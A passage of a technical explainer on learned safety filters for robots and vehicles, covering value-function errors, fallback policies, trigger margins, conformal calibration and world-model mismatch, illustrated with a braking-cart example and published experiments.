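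An underestimate does less harm. If the simulator's brakes reach only 3.2 m/s², the learned value is based on a stopping distance of 10 m from 8 m/s, and the filter intervenes up to 2 m too early. The filter is no longer least restrictive, but the cart is still safe.

Ordinary training does not bias the learned value towards underestimating the true one, which is the harmless direction. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined DeepReach in *ConDR*. DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for V, using a loss that penalizes errors in both directions equally. In a collision-avoidance problem with two aircraft and six state variables, the learned value was above the true one in 53% of states. In avoid-only critics trained by reinforcement learning, discounting pushes the value further upwards.

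### What a bound on the error guarantees

Part of the first property survives if the error has a known bound. Suppose that Q_learned is within e of Q for every state and action, and that the filter passes a task action only if Q_learned(s, a_task) ≥ e. Then

Q(s, a_task) ≥ Q_learned(s, a_task) − e ≥ 0.

Q is the smaller of l(s) and V(s′), so V(s′) is also at least 0. Every action the filter passes therefore leads to a state from which some policy can avoid failure. The same argument applies to a filter that predicts s′ and requires V_learned(s′) ≥ e.

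The second property holds in a weaker form. If Q(s, a_task) is at least 2e, then Q_learned is at least e and the filter passes the action. The filter can therefore intervene needlessly only when the action's true Q is between 0 and 2e.

For the critic from the simulator with strong brakes, the error is v²/40, which is at most 1.6 m if the cart never exceeds 8 m/s. With a margin of e = 1.6 m, the filter requires 8 m of room at 8 m/s, which is exactly what the cart needs. At 4 m/s it requires 3.2 m, although the cart needs only 2 m. A single margin has to cover the largest error, so the filter is more restrictive than necessary wherever the error is smaller.

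The difficult part is proving that the bound holds everywhere. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) do this for small systems with known equations of motion. They substitute the network into the differential equation for V and measure the residual, the difference between the two sides. If the residual is at most ε₂ everywhere and the network's error at the final time is at most ε₁, the learned value is within ε₁ + ε₂ × (time remaining) of the true one.

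An automated solver checks the residual over whole regions of states instead of at samples. It searches for a state where the residual exceeds the limit. If it finds one, the network is trained further around that state and the search is repeated. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound holds throughout the region. The worked example is a double integrator, which has the same position and speed variables as the cart. Problems of this kind are undecidable in general. The bound also grows with the time horizon, so it can't guarantee safety indefinitely.

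### The fallback may not be the policy that the value describes

Even a proved bound on the error in V shows only that *some* policy can avoid failure. The fallback may still fail because of the gap between V_best and V_fallback. If the cart's fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 10.67 m to stop from 8 m/s. Even with the exact V (e = 0), the filter hands control to the fallback when the cart is little more than 8 m from the wall, so the cart hits the wall at up to 4 m/s.

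A learned critic can create this gap by itself, because the fallback chooses the action with the highest Q_learned. Let a_best be the action with the highest Q and a_chosen the one with the highest Q_learned. With an error of at most e,

Q(s, a_chosen) ≥ Q_learned(s, a_chosen) − e ≥ Q_learned(s, a_best) − e ≥ Q(s, a_best) − 2e = V(s) − 2e.

The fallback can therefore lose up to 2e of true safety value at each step, so a margin of e at the trigger doesn't cover the loss.

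For the cart, coasting for 0.1 s at 8 m/s lowers V by 0.8 m, while full braking leaves it unchanged. At any lower speed, a critic that is 0.4 m too high for coasting and 0.4 m too low for braking ranks coasting first. With a trigger margin of 0.4 m, the filter takes control early enough to stop the cart but then coasts into the wall. A faster control loop makes the problem worse. With steps of 0.02 s, coasting at 8 m/s lowers V by only 0.16 m per step, so errors of just over 0.08 m are enough to reverse the ranking. The critic's errors for two actions in the same state may well be similar, which would preserve the ranking, but a bound on the size of the errors doesn't guarantee that they are.

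An experiment by Givens and colleagues shows that a cautious trigger may not make up for a bad fallback. They removed the training-loss term that stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe. The resulting filter missed no unsafe states and was in control the whole time. Its aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, compared with 17.8% when they flew straight ahead without a filter.

To keep the first property, a builder has to compare the *monitor*, the number that triggers the filter, with the fallback that will actually take over. Call the monitor M(s, a). Two conditions are sufficient, provided that the system starts in a state from which the fallback succeeds:

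1. The monitor never exceeds the fallback's own value: M(s, a) ≤ min{ l(s), V_fallback(s′) }.
2. The fallback can keep the system inside the region that the filter accepts.

If the filter passes an action because M(s, a) ≥ 0, then V_fallback(s′) ≥ 0, so the fallback could take over successfully from the next state. If the filter overrides the action, the fallback acts and keeps the system in the accepted region. Either way, the fallback remains able to prevent failure at every later step. This is Hsu and colleagues' theorem in terms of values.

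When V_fallback covers all future time, the second condition follows from the first, because V_fallback can't decrease while the fallback is in control. When V_fallback covers only a limited horizon, the second condition needs a separate check. For example, if the weak fallback takes over at 8 m/s, the cart travels 6.5 m in the first second. If it starts 7 m from the wall, a value with a one-second horizon is +0.5, even though the cart hits the wall just after that second ends.

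The conditions allow M to be far below V and don't involve the best possible policy. This helps in practice because a builder can measure V_fallback by running the fallback, but usually can't measure V_best. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) defines the error relative to the fallback. Its correction δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned fallback fails, so the fallback succeeds from every state with a learned value above δ, over the horizon considered.

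For the cart with the exact V and the weak fallback, δ is the difference between the two stopping distances at top speed, 10.67 − 8 = 2.67 m. Finding δ exactly is a hard optimization problem, so Lin and Bansal estimate it by running the fallback from sampled states. They tried this with a deliberately undertrained network on a car that had to avoid a disc with a radius of 0.25 m. The estimated correction was 0.37, more than the radius of the disc. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies a later version of this correction and treats the uncorrected safe set as only a candidate.

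### Why a low average error is weak evidence

Average error and classification accuracy, the figures usually reported for a network, can be very misleading for a filter. The critic trained with brakes of 5 m/s² gets the sign of the value right for 99.2% of cart states with distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 10 m/s. Yet the cart crashes in every run where the task policy coasts toward the wall at 8 m/s.

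The wrongly classified states form a thin strip along the boundary of the safe set. A least-restrictive filter lets the task policy take the system up to that boundary, so a run in which the filter has to act is likely to pass through the strip. Errors in the value function deep inside the safe set hardly matter unless they change its sign.

Givens and colleagues measured both kinds of performance on a two-aircraft problem with three state variables, small enough to solve exactly on a grid. One aircraft flies straight unless the filter intervenes, and the other steers towards it. All runs began in states that the exact solution classifies as safe. *Overlap* is the size of the intersection of the learned and true unsafe sets divided by the size of their union, so 1 is a perfect match. MADR is a version of DeepReach that also trains on simulated runs, and ConDR is Givens and colleagues' own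 method.

| Value function | Overlap | Unsafe states classified as safe | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 17.8% |
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 4.6% |
| MADR | 0.952 | 2.66% | 9.0% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.0% |
| ConDR combined with MADR | 0.963 | 1.72% | 7.7% |

ConDR has the worst overlap but the fewest collisions. Overlap counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but only overestimates cause missed interventions. The share of unsafe states classified as safe ranks the four methods in the same order as their collision rates, but it doesn't indicate how high those rates are. For example, DeepReach misclassified about one unsafe state in 450 and collided in about one run in 22.

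Safety also depends on which part of the boundary the task policy visits. In *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) trained a value function and a controller together for a simulated quadcopter with six state variables. When that controller was the task policy, 2.3% of the filtered runs were unsafe. With a standard linear controller and the same learned value function, 57.3% were unsafe. An exact filter is safe under any task policy, but good results for a learned filter may hold only for the task policy used in the test. A task policy that learns while the filter is running can also learn to exploit the value function's overestimates.

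Some training methods give more weight to the states that matter. Solanki and colleagues add the largest error in each batch to the average error, because a low average can hide regions with large errors. *FAITH* stores unsafe and near-boundary experience in a large buffer, so the critic keeps training on it when the task policy changes. Neither method bounds the error by itself, and *FAITH* describes its critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

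### When the real system differs from the training model

A critic that is accurate for the simulator can still be wrong for the real machine. Sue and colleagues trained a filter to keep a soft silicone limb, bent by heated wires, within 30° of its rest position. The best simulator they could fit had a typical error of about 15°, half the limit. In theory, the filter should intervene when the critic's value falls to 0. On the real limb, they had to raise that threshold to 90, which kept the limb within the limit but made the filter very conservative.

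Filters trained on the predictions of a world model have the same problem, but it is harder to detect. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the filter theorem to systems with learned internal states, including chatbots. The extended theorem guarantees that the *internal* state never enters the failure set. Whether the real system avoids failure depends on how well the internal state and its predicted changes match the world.

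In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model and a safety value on 1,500 runs of a simulated car. They then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5, so the car travelled farther in each step than the world model predicted. Two existing warning signals did not respond to the change, and the car collided with an obstacle when either was used.

The first signal comes from UNISafe, a filter that trains several predictors and treats a state as unsafe when their predictions differ too much. The predictions differed no more inside the slippery zone than outside it, because the predictors were all trained on the same data and were wrong in the same way.

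The second comes from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), which introduces ACoFi. After each step, ACoFi computes the critic's training target from the new observation and compares it with the earlier prediction. If the prediction was too high, the filter raises its switching threshold. In the slippery zone, the measured error stayed at zero for several steps. The prediction and the target both come from the same critic, so the comparison only tests whether the critic is consistent with itself, and the measured error can be zero even when the critic is wrong.

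ACoFi's formal guarantee has the same limitation. It bounds the long-run share of steps at which a task action leads to a *learned* value below the chosen margin. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and state that the method doesn't certify the fallback. In their simulations, ACoFi still had fewer safety violations than a fixed trigger.

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. The recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest learned value that it can find inside the ball:

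V_cautious = min of V_learned(z) over all latent states z within the radius.

When the predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves almost as before. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the other filters. When the world model was disturbed by changing its time step or feeding it old images, the method had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled, which is safe but doesn't complete the task.

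In the hardware experiments, a real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The experiments replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed. When the arm jerked the pan suddenly, ACoFi and a filter without adaptation prevented few of the failures, while UNISafe and the new method prevented many. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the best of the other methods saved half as many throws as the new one. The search for the lowest value roughly doubled the computing time, from 18 to 40 milliseconds per step.

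The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than these results show. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a 10-second run with the real arm's settings, and assuming new runs resemble the calibration runs, the error may exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps, and this limit holds with a probability of at least 75%. A latent state inside the ball may still be unsafe, because the value function was learned from the same faulty world model. Cao and Bansal state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. The method can also respond to a mismatch only after the sensors have shown one.

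### When the latent state omits what matters

More accurate predictions don't help if the latent state lacks the quantity that determines safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax exceed 72 °C. The task policy leaves the pan on the plate, so the filter has to lift it off in time. A filter that learned from colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

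A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of the colour images as safe or overheated from their latent states, but its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was only 63%. Kim and colleagues also estimated that the latent states removed 22% of the uncertainty about the label for colour images and 80% for infrared.

On average, the colour-only filter intervened before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback then left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had not learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the critic had no basis for ranking lifting above waiting. In this experiment, the fallback contributed more to the failure than the trigger did.

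In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill once it happens, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. They ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the world model's prediction for the action sequence that caused each spill. The colour-only model gave more than half of these sequences a failure probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so only once.

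A value computed from the camera image alone can't be right for both the full and the empty bottle. Under the strict rule Hsu and colleagues give for such cases, a set of possible states counts as a failure if any state in it is a failure. A filter that followed this rule would treat every opaque bottle as full. Training on a mixture of full and empty bottles doesn't enforce the rule, and can lead the network to overestimate how safe the full ones are.

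Kim and colleagues repaired the two systems differently. For the bottle, they used the recorded spills to choose a lower threshold for the failure probability at which the filter intervenes. The new thresholds were 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. Both filters then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter permitted 18% of the pouring motions, and the filter with touch permitted 60%. Lowering the threshold made the camera-only filter as safe as the other but caused many more needless interventions.

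For the wax, the world model still took only colour images as input but was trained to predict infrared images as well. With this training, the new fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the deployed robot. The latent state still contained little information about the temperature, and the filter timed its interventions poorly, acting earlier and at more scattered temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The repair also assumes that the builder knows which quantity is missing and can measure it during training.

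### Correcting the value before deployment

If the equations of motion are known, a builder can remove overestimates during training, before the filter runs, as Givens and colleagues do in ConDR. They first design the network so that its output can never exceed l. They then change the loss so that the residual of the differential equation lies at least ε on the safe side of zero, which pushes the learned value below the true one. Another term keeps the value from falling so low that every state counts as unsafe.

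A value that meets these requirements exactly is provably never above V and at most ε × (time remaining) below it. A trained network meets them only approximately. In four test systems, ConDR violated the inequality required for this bound in 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and MADR. In the six-variable aircraft problem, against an opponent that had learned to cause collisions, 7.8% of ConDR's runs from safe states ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach.

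Raising the trigger let DeepReach and MADR match ConDR's zero collisions in the three-variable aircraft problem, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. The margin ε gives some protection against an inaccurate model. When Givens and colleagues made the opponent faster and the filtered aircraft slower, the collision rate stayed about the same until the relative change in speed roughly equaled ε.

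HJ-Patch, the method of Tonkens and colleagues, instead corrects a value function after it has been learned. It evaluates the function on a grid and starts with the points near the learned boundary, where V_learned is close to 0. If the value would fall even under the best possible action, HJ-Patch lowers the value at that point by a small step. It then repeats the check on the points whose values changed and on their neighbours near the boundary, until no value changes.

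In the cart example, if the learned value is x − v²/10, it falls by 0.2 m for every metre travelled under full braking at 4 m/s². The algorithm therefore lowers the values near the boundary, which moves the boundary outwards until it reaches the true one, x = v²/8. If the learned value is the underestimate x − v²/6.4, it rises by 0.25 m per metre under the same braking, so the algorithm changes nothing. The algorithm removes overestimates near the boundary but can't restore safe states that the network has wrongly classified as unsafe.

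Tonkens and colleagues prove that, if their patching algorithm converges, it finds the largest part of the learned safe set in which a controller can keep the system forever. The proof assumes known dynamics, and it applies to a continuous system only if the grid is fine enough. In a cruise-control problem with two state variables, they damaged a correct value function near its boundary, and 51% of the test runs failed. After patching, none of the 100 runs failed. Patching needed less than 1% of the updates required to recompute the value function over the whole grid.

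For a quadcopter with four state variables, patching a learned value function reduced the share of unsafe runs from 66.1% to 4.4%. Recomputing the whole grid reduced it to 2.0% but took about 13 times as much computation. In the problem with six state variables, the grid had to be coarse. With the linear controller, patching reduced unsafe runs from 57.3% to 0.7%, while full recomputation reduced them only to 16.2%. With the controller trained alongside the value function, full recomputation raised the rate from 2.3% to 6.1%. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid caused the remaining failures. They estimate that patching extends grid methods by one or two state variables, which is not enough for humanoid robots.

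## Setting the trigger margin

A builder who can't correct a learned safety value can still make the filter intervene earlier by raising the *trigger margin*, the value below which the filter takes control. For a simple machine, the builder can calculate the margin. Many learned values have no physical unit, so the builder has to set the margin using tests or recorded errors.

### Checking the state or the proposed action

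A *state trigger* uses only the current state and passes the task action if V(s) is at least the margin. An *action trigger* also uses the proposed action and passes it if Q(s, a_task), or equivalently the value of the predicted next state, is at least the margin.

Suppose the cart's exact value is known. One step of full throttle from speed v carries the cart 0.1v + 0.01 metres and lowers V by 1.5 times that distance, or 0.15v + 0.015. At 8 m/s, V falls by 1.215 m. A state trigger with no margin would allow full throttle at V = 0.5, and one step later V would be −0.715. The state trigger therefore needs a margin of 1.215 m. An exact action trigger needs no margin, because Q already includes the fall in V.

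If the task policy outputs full throttle at 8 m/s, both triggers take control at the same distance, 9.215 m from the wall. They differ when the task policy outputs a milder action. At 9 m, V is 1. Coasting for one step would lower V by 0.8 and full braking would not lower it at all, so the action trigger allows both actions, while the state trigger overrides them.

Agile But Safe uses a state trigger. Its value network receives the robot's velocity, the goal position and the distances to obstacles, but not the proposed action. The filters by Sue and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues use action triggers, which evaluate the proposed action. An action trigger is less restrictive, but it depends on the critic or world model being right about that action, which may have been rare in training.

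### Adding up the causes

For a state trigger, the margin is a sum of three terms:

1. **Control step.** The largest amount by which V can fall in one step under any task action. For the cart at 8 m/s, this is 1.215 m.
2. **Delay.** The largest further fall before a new command takes effect. If the cart's commands arrive one step late, a second step of full throttle may follow the first. It starts from 8.2 m/s and costs another 1.245 m, which brings the margin to 2.46 m.
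3. **Value error.** The largest amount by which the learned value exceeds the value of the fallback that will take over. The critic from the simulator with 5 m/s² brakes overestimates V by 1.6 m at 8 m/s, which brings the margin to 4.06 m.

An action trigger removes the control-step term but not the others. If the filter evaluates Q on a state that is one step old, the delay still adds 1.245 m. The value error adds 1.68 m, slightly more than before because Q refers to the next state, where the cart is moving at 8.2 m/s. The total is about 2.9 m.

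A builder can remove most of the delay term by using the commands already sent to predict the state in which the new command will take effect, and evaluating Q at that state. Without a model to predict that state, the builder can train the critic in a simulator with the same delay and include the pending command in the state.

All three terms depend on speed. For a state trigger they add up to

m(v) = 0.3v + 0.06 + v²/40.

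The next table compares this margin with a fixed margin of 4.06 m. The last two columns give the distance from the wall at which the filter takes control.

| Speed (m/s) | Step (m) | Delay (m) | Value error (m) | Margin needed (m) | Takes control, margin m(v) | Takes control, fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.215 | 1.245 | 1.600 | 4.06 | 10.46 m | 10.46 m |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.645 | 0.400 | 1.66 | 3.26 m | 5.66 m |
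| 1 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.385 | 0.49 m | 4.16 m |

At 1 m/s, the fixed margin makes the filter intervene more than eight times as far from the wall as necessary. A cart with this filter could never park within 4.06 m of the wall, because the filter takes control there even when the cart is at a standstill. The fixed margin is also unsafe above the speed it was calculated for, since at 10 m/s the cart needs 5.56 m.

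The calculation requires a value in known units and a known worst case. Otherwise, a builder can estimate the step and delay terms from recorded runs by taking the largest drop in the learned value over the relevant number of steps, separately for slow and fast motion. The recordings include only drops that the recorded policies caused, so a more aggressive task policy may need a larger margin.

### What tests of thresholds have found

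Borquez and colleagues tested the effect of the control step on their simulated rocket, which has to reach a landing pad within one second. With the sign convention used here, a positive value means the rocket can still reach the pad in time. With a state trigger at zero, checked every 0.0005 s, the rocket ended up slightly outside the pad. With the same time step and a margin of 0.1, it reached the pad. They attribute the miss to late switching, because the rocket can cross the boundary in the time between two checks.

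The test shows one trajectory per setting. The rocket's value also came from a neural network, so the margin may have compensated for both learning errors and the time step. A second simulation, with a blimp among spherical obstacles, is closer to a safety problem and used a value computed on a grid. With a threshold of zero, the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles because the filter switched only once the value was already negative. A real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot driving at 0.3 m/s, avoided every obstacle with the threshold raised to 0.05. Besides a margin, the paper suggests shortening the time step near the boundary or computing the value for discrete steps.

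He and colleagues tried four margins in Agile But Safe. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs. The remaining episodes timed out.

| Margin | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78.0 ± 2.1% | 5.0 ± 0.6% | 17.0% |
| 0.01 | 78.1 ± 3.4% | 5.8 ± 1.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.05 | 79.1 ± 4.4% | 5.7 ± 2.9% | 15.2% |
| 0.1 | 75.8 ± 2.0% | 4.3 ± 0.6% | 19.9% |

They chose a margin of 0.05 and concluded that the system is robust to the choice of threshold. The differences between the first three rows are much smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest margin may have prevented a few collisions while causing more timeouts, but three training runs are too few to be sure.

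A margin of 0.1 is small compared with the training labels, although He and colleagues consider it large because the network's output lies between −1 and 1. In the last ten steps before a collision, the label falls by 0.2 per step, so all four margins are smaller than the difference between two neighbouring labels. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about what a margin of 0.3 or 0.5 would do. The search for a recovery command uses the same threshold, so a larger margin makes the robot start recovering earlier and limits it to more cautious commands.

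The effect is much stronger in the model-free filter of Sue and colleagues, whose threshold applies to a sum of rewards rather than a distance. For a simulated double integrator, every state the network rated above zero was in the true safe set, so the filter needed no margin. For a simulated car that had to drive around a central obstacle, a parameter search gave a margin of 67.38.

In the car simulation, raising the threshold made the filter safer and lowered the task reward. At a threshold of 67.38, every test episode with the task policy trained alongside the filter was safe, compared with 1.7% of episodes without a filter, while the average reward fell from 46.4 to 7.1. The other two fully safe methods in the comparison earned less reward. With the same threshold, three other task policies, one of them random, also had no violations. A fourth, trained with the PPO algorithm, was safe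 in 98.8% of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to randomness in the policies' actions.

A threshold found in this way is specific to one critic and one machine. Retraining the critic can change the scale of its errors, and so can moving it from the simulator to hardware, as happened with the soft robotic limb.

### Calibrating the margin on recorded errors

*Conformal prediction* replaces the search with a rule for choosing a threshold from ranked errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply it to a learned safety value in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*.

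They record runs and pick one random state from each, since states from the same run resemble one another. From each of these n states they run the fallback in simulation and compute the value that it actually achieves. The error is the amount by which the learned value was too high, or zero if it was too low. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable error rate α, and use as the margin the error with rank

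(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 states and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If a new state comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than the margin is at least 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the new and recorded states are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability.

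The number of recorded states limits the guarantee. With 99 states, the highest possible guarantee is 99%, and the margin is then the largest recorded error. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 states. The stated rate is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, so the true rate for a particular margin can be higher or lower. With 99 states and α = 5%, it typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

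More importantly, the guarantee covers one randomly chosen state, not a whole run or the states in which the filter has to make a difficult decision. Suppose the cart's calibration states have speeds spread evenly between 0 and 8 m/s. The critic's error is v²/40, so a margin of 1.44 m covers the 95% of these states with speeds below 7.6 m/s. But if the task policy always coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s, the error is 1.6 m every time. The cart then hits the wall in about one run in five, at up to 1.1 m/s, even with an action trigger and no delay.

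Tabbara and colleagues' calibration also misses the optimism that discounting causes, because they compute the fallback's achieved value with the same discount factor as in training. Recording the lowest undiscounted l in each run would fix this.

A filter can also use several value functions, each with its own fallback and margin. It passes an action if at least one of the values is still positive after subtracting its margin. This makes the filter less restrictive, but their error probabilities can add up. With five value functions and α = 5% for each, the chance that at least one is too optimistic about a state could be as high as 25%.

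Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction differently in AnySafe, to set the size of the failure set. Their l measures the difference between images, and no value of that difference naturally marks where failure begins. For a simulated car, they labelled two images as similar if the car's positions were within 0.5 m of each other, and chose the threshold that recognizes at least 99.5% of such pairs. They repeated the calibration for 0.4 m and 0.3 m. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.57, 0.48 and 0.38 m respectively, so the threshold did control the distance. But the fallback still entered the failure set from between 8% and 12% of the starting states that were truly safe.

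The guarantee in AnySafe covers the similarity measure but not the learned value. The filter applies the same threshold to both, and Agrawal and colleagues say they assume the learned value's errors are marginal. In the car simulation, they also added 0.1 to the threshold by hand.

### When the margin changes the data

A margin calibrated on one set of runs can become wrong once the filter uses it. Tabbara and colleagues collect their calibration states while running a filter that triggers at zero. The finished filter intervenes earlier, so the system reaches different states, where the errors may be larger. They acknowledge that this can violate exchangeability.

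*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous distribution shift". It considers a robot moving among agents that react to it. When the robot becomes more cautious, the other agents change their behavior, so the earlier prediction errors are out of date. The paper seeks a margin that remains correct for the data generated when the robot uses it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead carries the old threshold over to the next policy and adds an offset that bounds how much the policy change can increase the errors.

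Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of such a shift using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a world model that predicts the next camera image in compressed form. Their calibration sample was skewed toward small movements, and their test sample toward large ones, for which the model's errors are larger. Under the strongest shift, an error limit meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 55.0%, although neither the world model nor the robot had changed.

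Mittal and Gupta corrected this by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common in the test sample. With weights estimated by a simple classifier, coverage rose to 90.9%. However, a few heavily weighted cases dominated, so the 500 calibration cases were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 reduced coverage to 83.8%.

This was a favourable case because the two samples differed in a single known quantity, the size of the movement. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the required weights are hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited the practical use of such methods. Weighting also can't help with states that the calibration runs never visited.

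Tabbara and colleagues deal with the shift by calibrating a second time. They run the finished filter from new starting states and record the lowest l in each run. The guarantee then applies to whole runs of the policy that will be deployed, as long as future runs start from similar states. If the builder uses the results to change the margin, the guarantee no longer applies, and the changed filter needs new runs.

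*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests a way to detect a shift while the robot operates. The method ranks each new case among the earlier ones. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely, so a running score that grows when the ranks are uneven warns of a shift.

### Moving the threshold during operation

ACoFi (short for Adaptive Conformal Filtering), the method of Huriot and colleagues, needs no separate calibration because it adjusts its threshold after every step. The user chooses a target miss rate α, a learning rate λ and a minimum ε for the learned value of the next state. The filter then repeats five operations:

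1. It observes the new state s′ and computes the critic's training target for the step just taken, R = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), V_learned(s′) }.
2. It computes the error, Q_learned(s, a) − R, or zero if that is negative, and adds it to a list of all errors so far.
3. If the error was larger than the current allowance q, the step counts as a miss. The filter updates a working miss rate: α_new = α_old + λ(α − miss), where miss is 1 or 0.
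4. It sets q to the error below which a share 1 − α_new of the list lies.
5. It passes the next task action only if Q_learned(s, a_task) exceeds q + γε + (1 − γ) l(s), where s is now the new state.

The threshold in the last step follows from the definition of R. R is at most (1 − γ) l(s) + γ V_learned(s′), so the next learned value is at least ε whenever R is at least γε + (1 − γ) l(s). R isn't available to the filter in advance, but it is at least Q_learned − q if the error stays within the allowance.

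In the first experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. A miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out at one miss in every five steps. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the working rate to zero. The allowance then becomes infinite, and the fallback takes over regardless of the critic's estimate. No error can exceed an infinite allowance, so the working rate rises again at the next step. If the working rate climbs above 1, the allowance drops to zero.

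Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this rule doesn't require exchangeable data. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT),

where α₁ is the initial working rate. If α₁ is 0.2, this is 17/T, or about 3 percentage points after 600 steps and 17 after 100.

This bound gives ACoFi's soft guarantee that, in the long run, task actions lead to a learned value below ε in at most a share α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also read it as a limit on the share of the task policy's *own* steps, but that doesn't follow, because steps under the fallback can bring the average down. If a system is near an obstacle for only 20 of the 600 steps in each run, the guarantee also allows the value to be below ε in all 20.

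The experiments used two simulated cars that steer by camera images. The first has to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed action trigger at ε = 0.1, which they had found to be the best compromise for the fixed filter. They tested both filters under the training conditions and with random disturbances to speed, steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as "low" if the *learned* value was 0.1 or less, which does not necessarily mean a collision.

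| Conditions | Low steps, no filter | Low steps, fixed | Low steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached every goal with either filter. ACoFi had fewer low-value steps under all conditions, but it also used the fallback more. The formal guarantee adds nothing here, because even the unfiltered car had a low value in only about 3% of steps, below the permitted 20%.

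The second car, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, drives among fixed and movable obstacles for 1,000 steps. The learned value was too low in 287 steps without a filter, 140 with the fixed filter, and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. Both filters used the fallback in roughly 420 to 460 steps, so ACoFi's advantage here came from intervening at better moments rather than much more often. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only about one with either filter.

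It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from adapting the threshold. Even with an allowance of zero, ACoFi's threshold is γε + (1 − γ) l(s), which is higher than the fixed threshold ε whenever l is greater than ε. With the second car's settings, γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, it is about 2ε at l = 0.5. The smallest improvement, from 140 low steps to 54, came with α = 0.5, which tolerates misses on half of the steps. The comparison doesn't include a filter with the (1 − γ) l(s) term but no adaptation, which would separate the two effects.

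Because ACoFi takes its quantile over all past errors, errors from earlier tasks can calibrate the filter for later ones. Huriot and colleagues recommend carrying these errors over when the tasks share the same source of error.

An adaptive margin can also make control less smooth. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compares an adaptive margin with a fixed conformal one in a filter for cruise control. The adaptive margin kept 318 of 360 episodes safe, compared with 302 for the fixed one, but it increased jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 9%. Penalizing changes in the action reduced jerk. The mildest penalty cut it by 8%, less than the required 10%, and lowered safety by up to 1.1 percentage points. Stronger penalties cut it by 31% to 70% but affected safety and speed control more. No setting met all the requirements,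 so the later experiments kept the original filter.

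## Handing control back without chattering or getting stuck

The trigger margin determines when the fallback takes over, but not when the task policy gets control back. Many filters have no separate rule for this. Those of Li and of Sue and colleagues, for example, repeat the same test at every step and return control as soon as the task policy passes it. Control may then alternate rapidly between the two policies (*chattering*), or the fallback may bring the system to a state from which the task policy never passes the test again (*deadlock*).

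### How one threshold produces chattering

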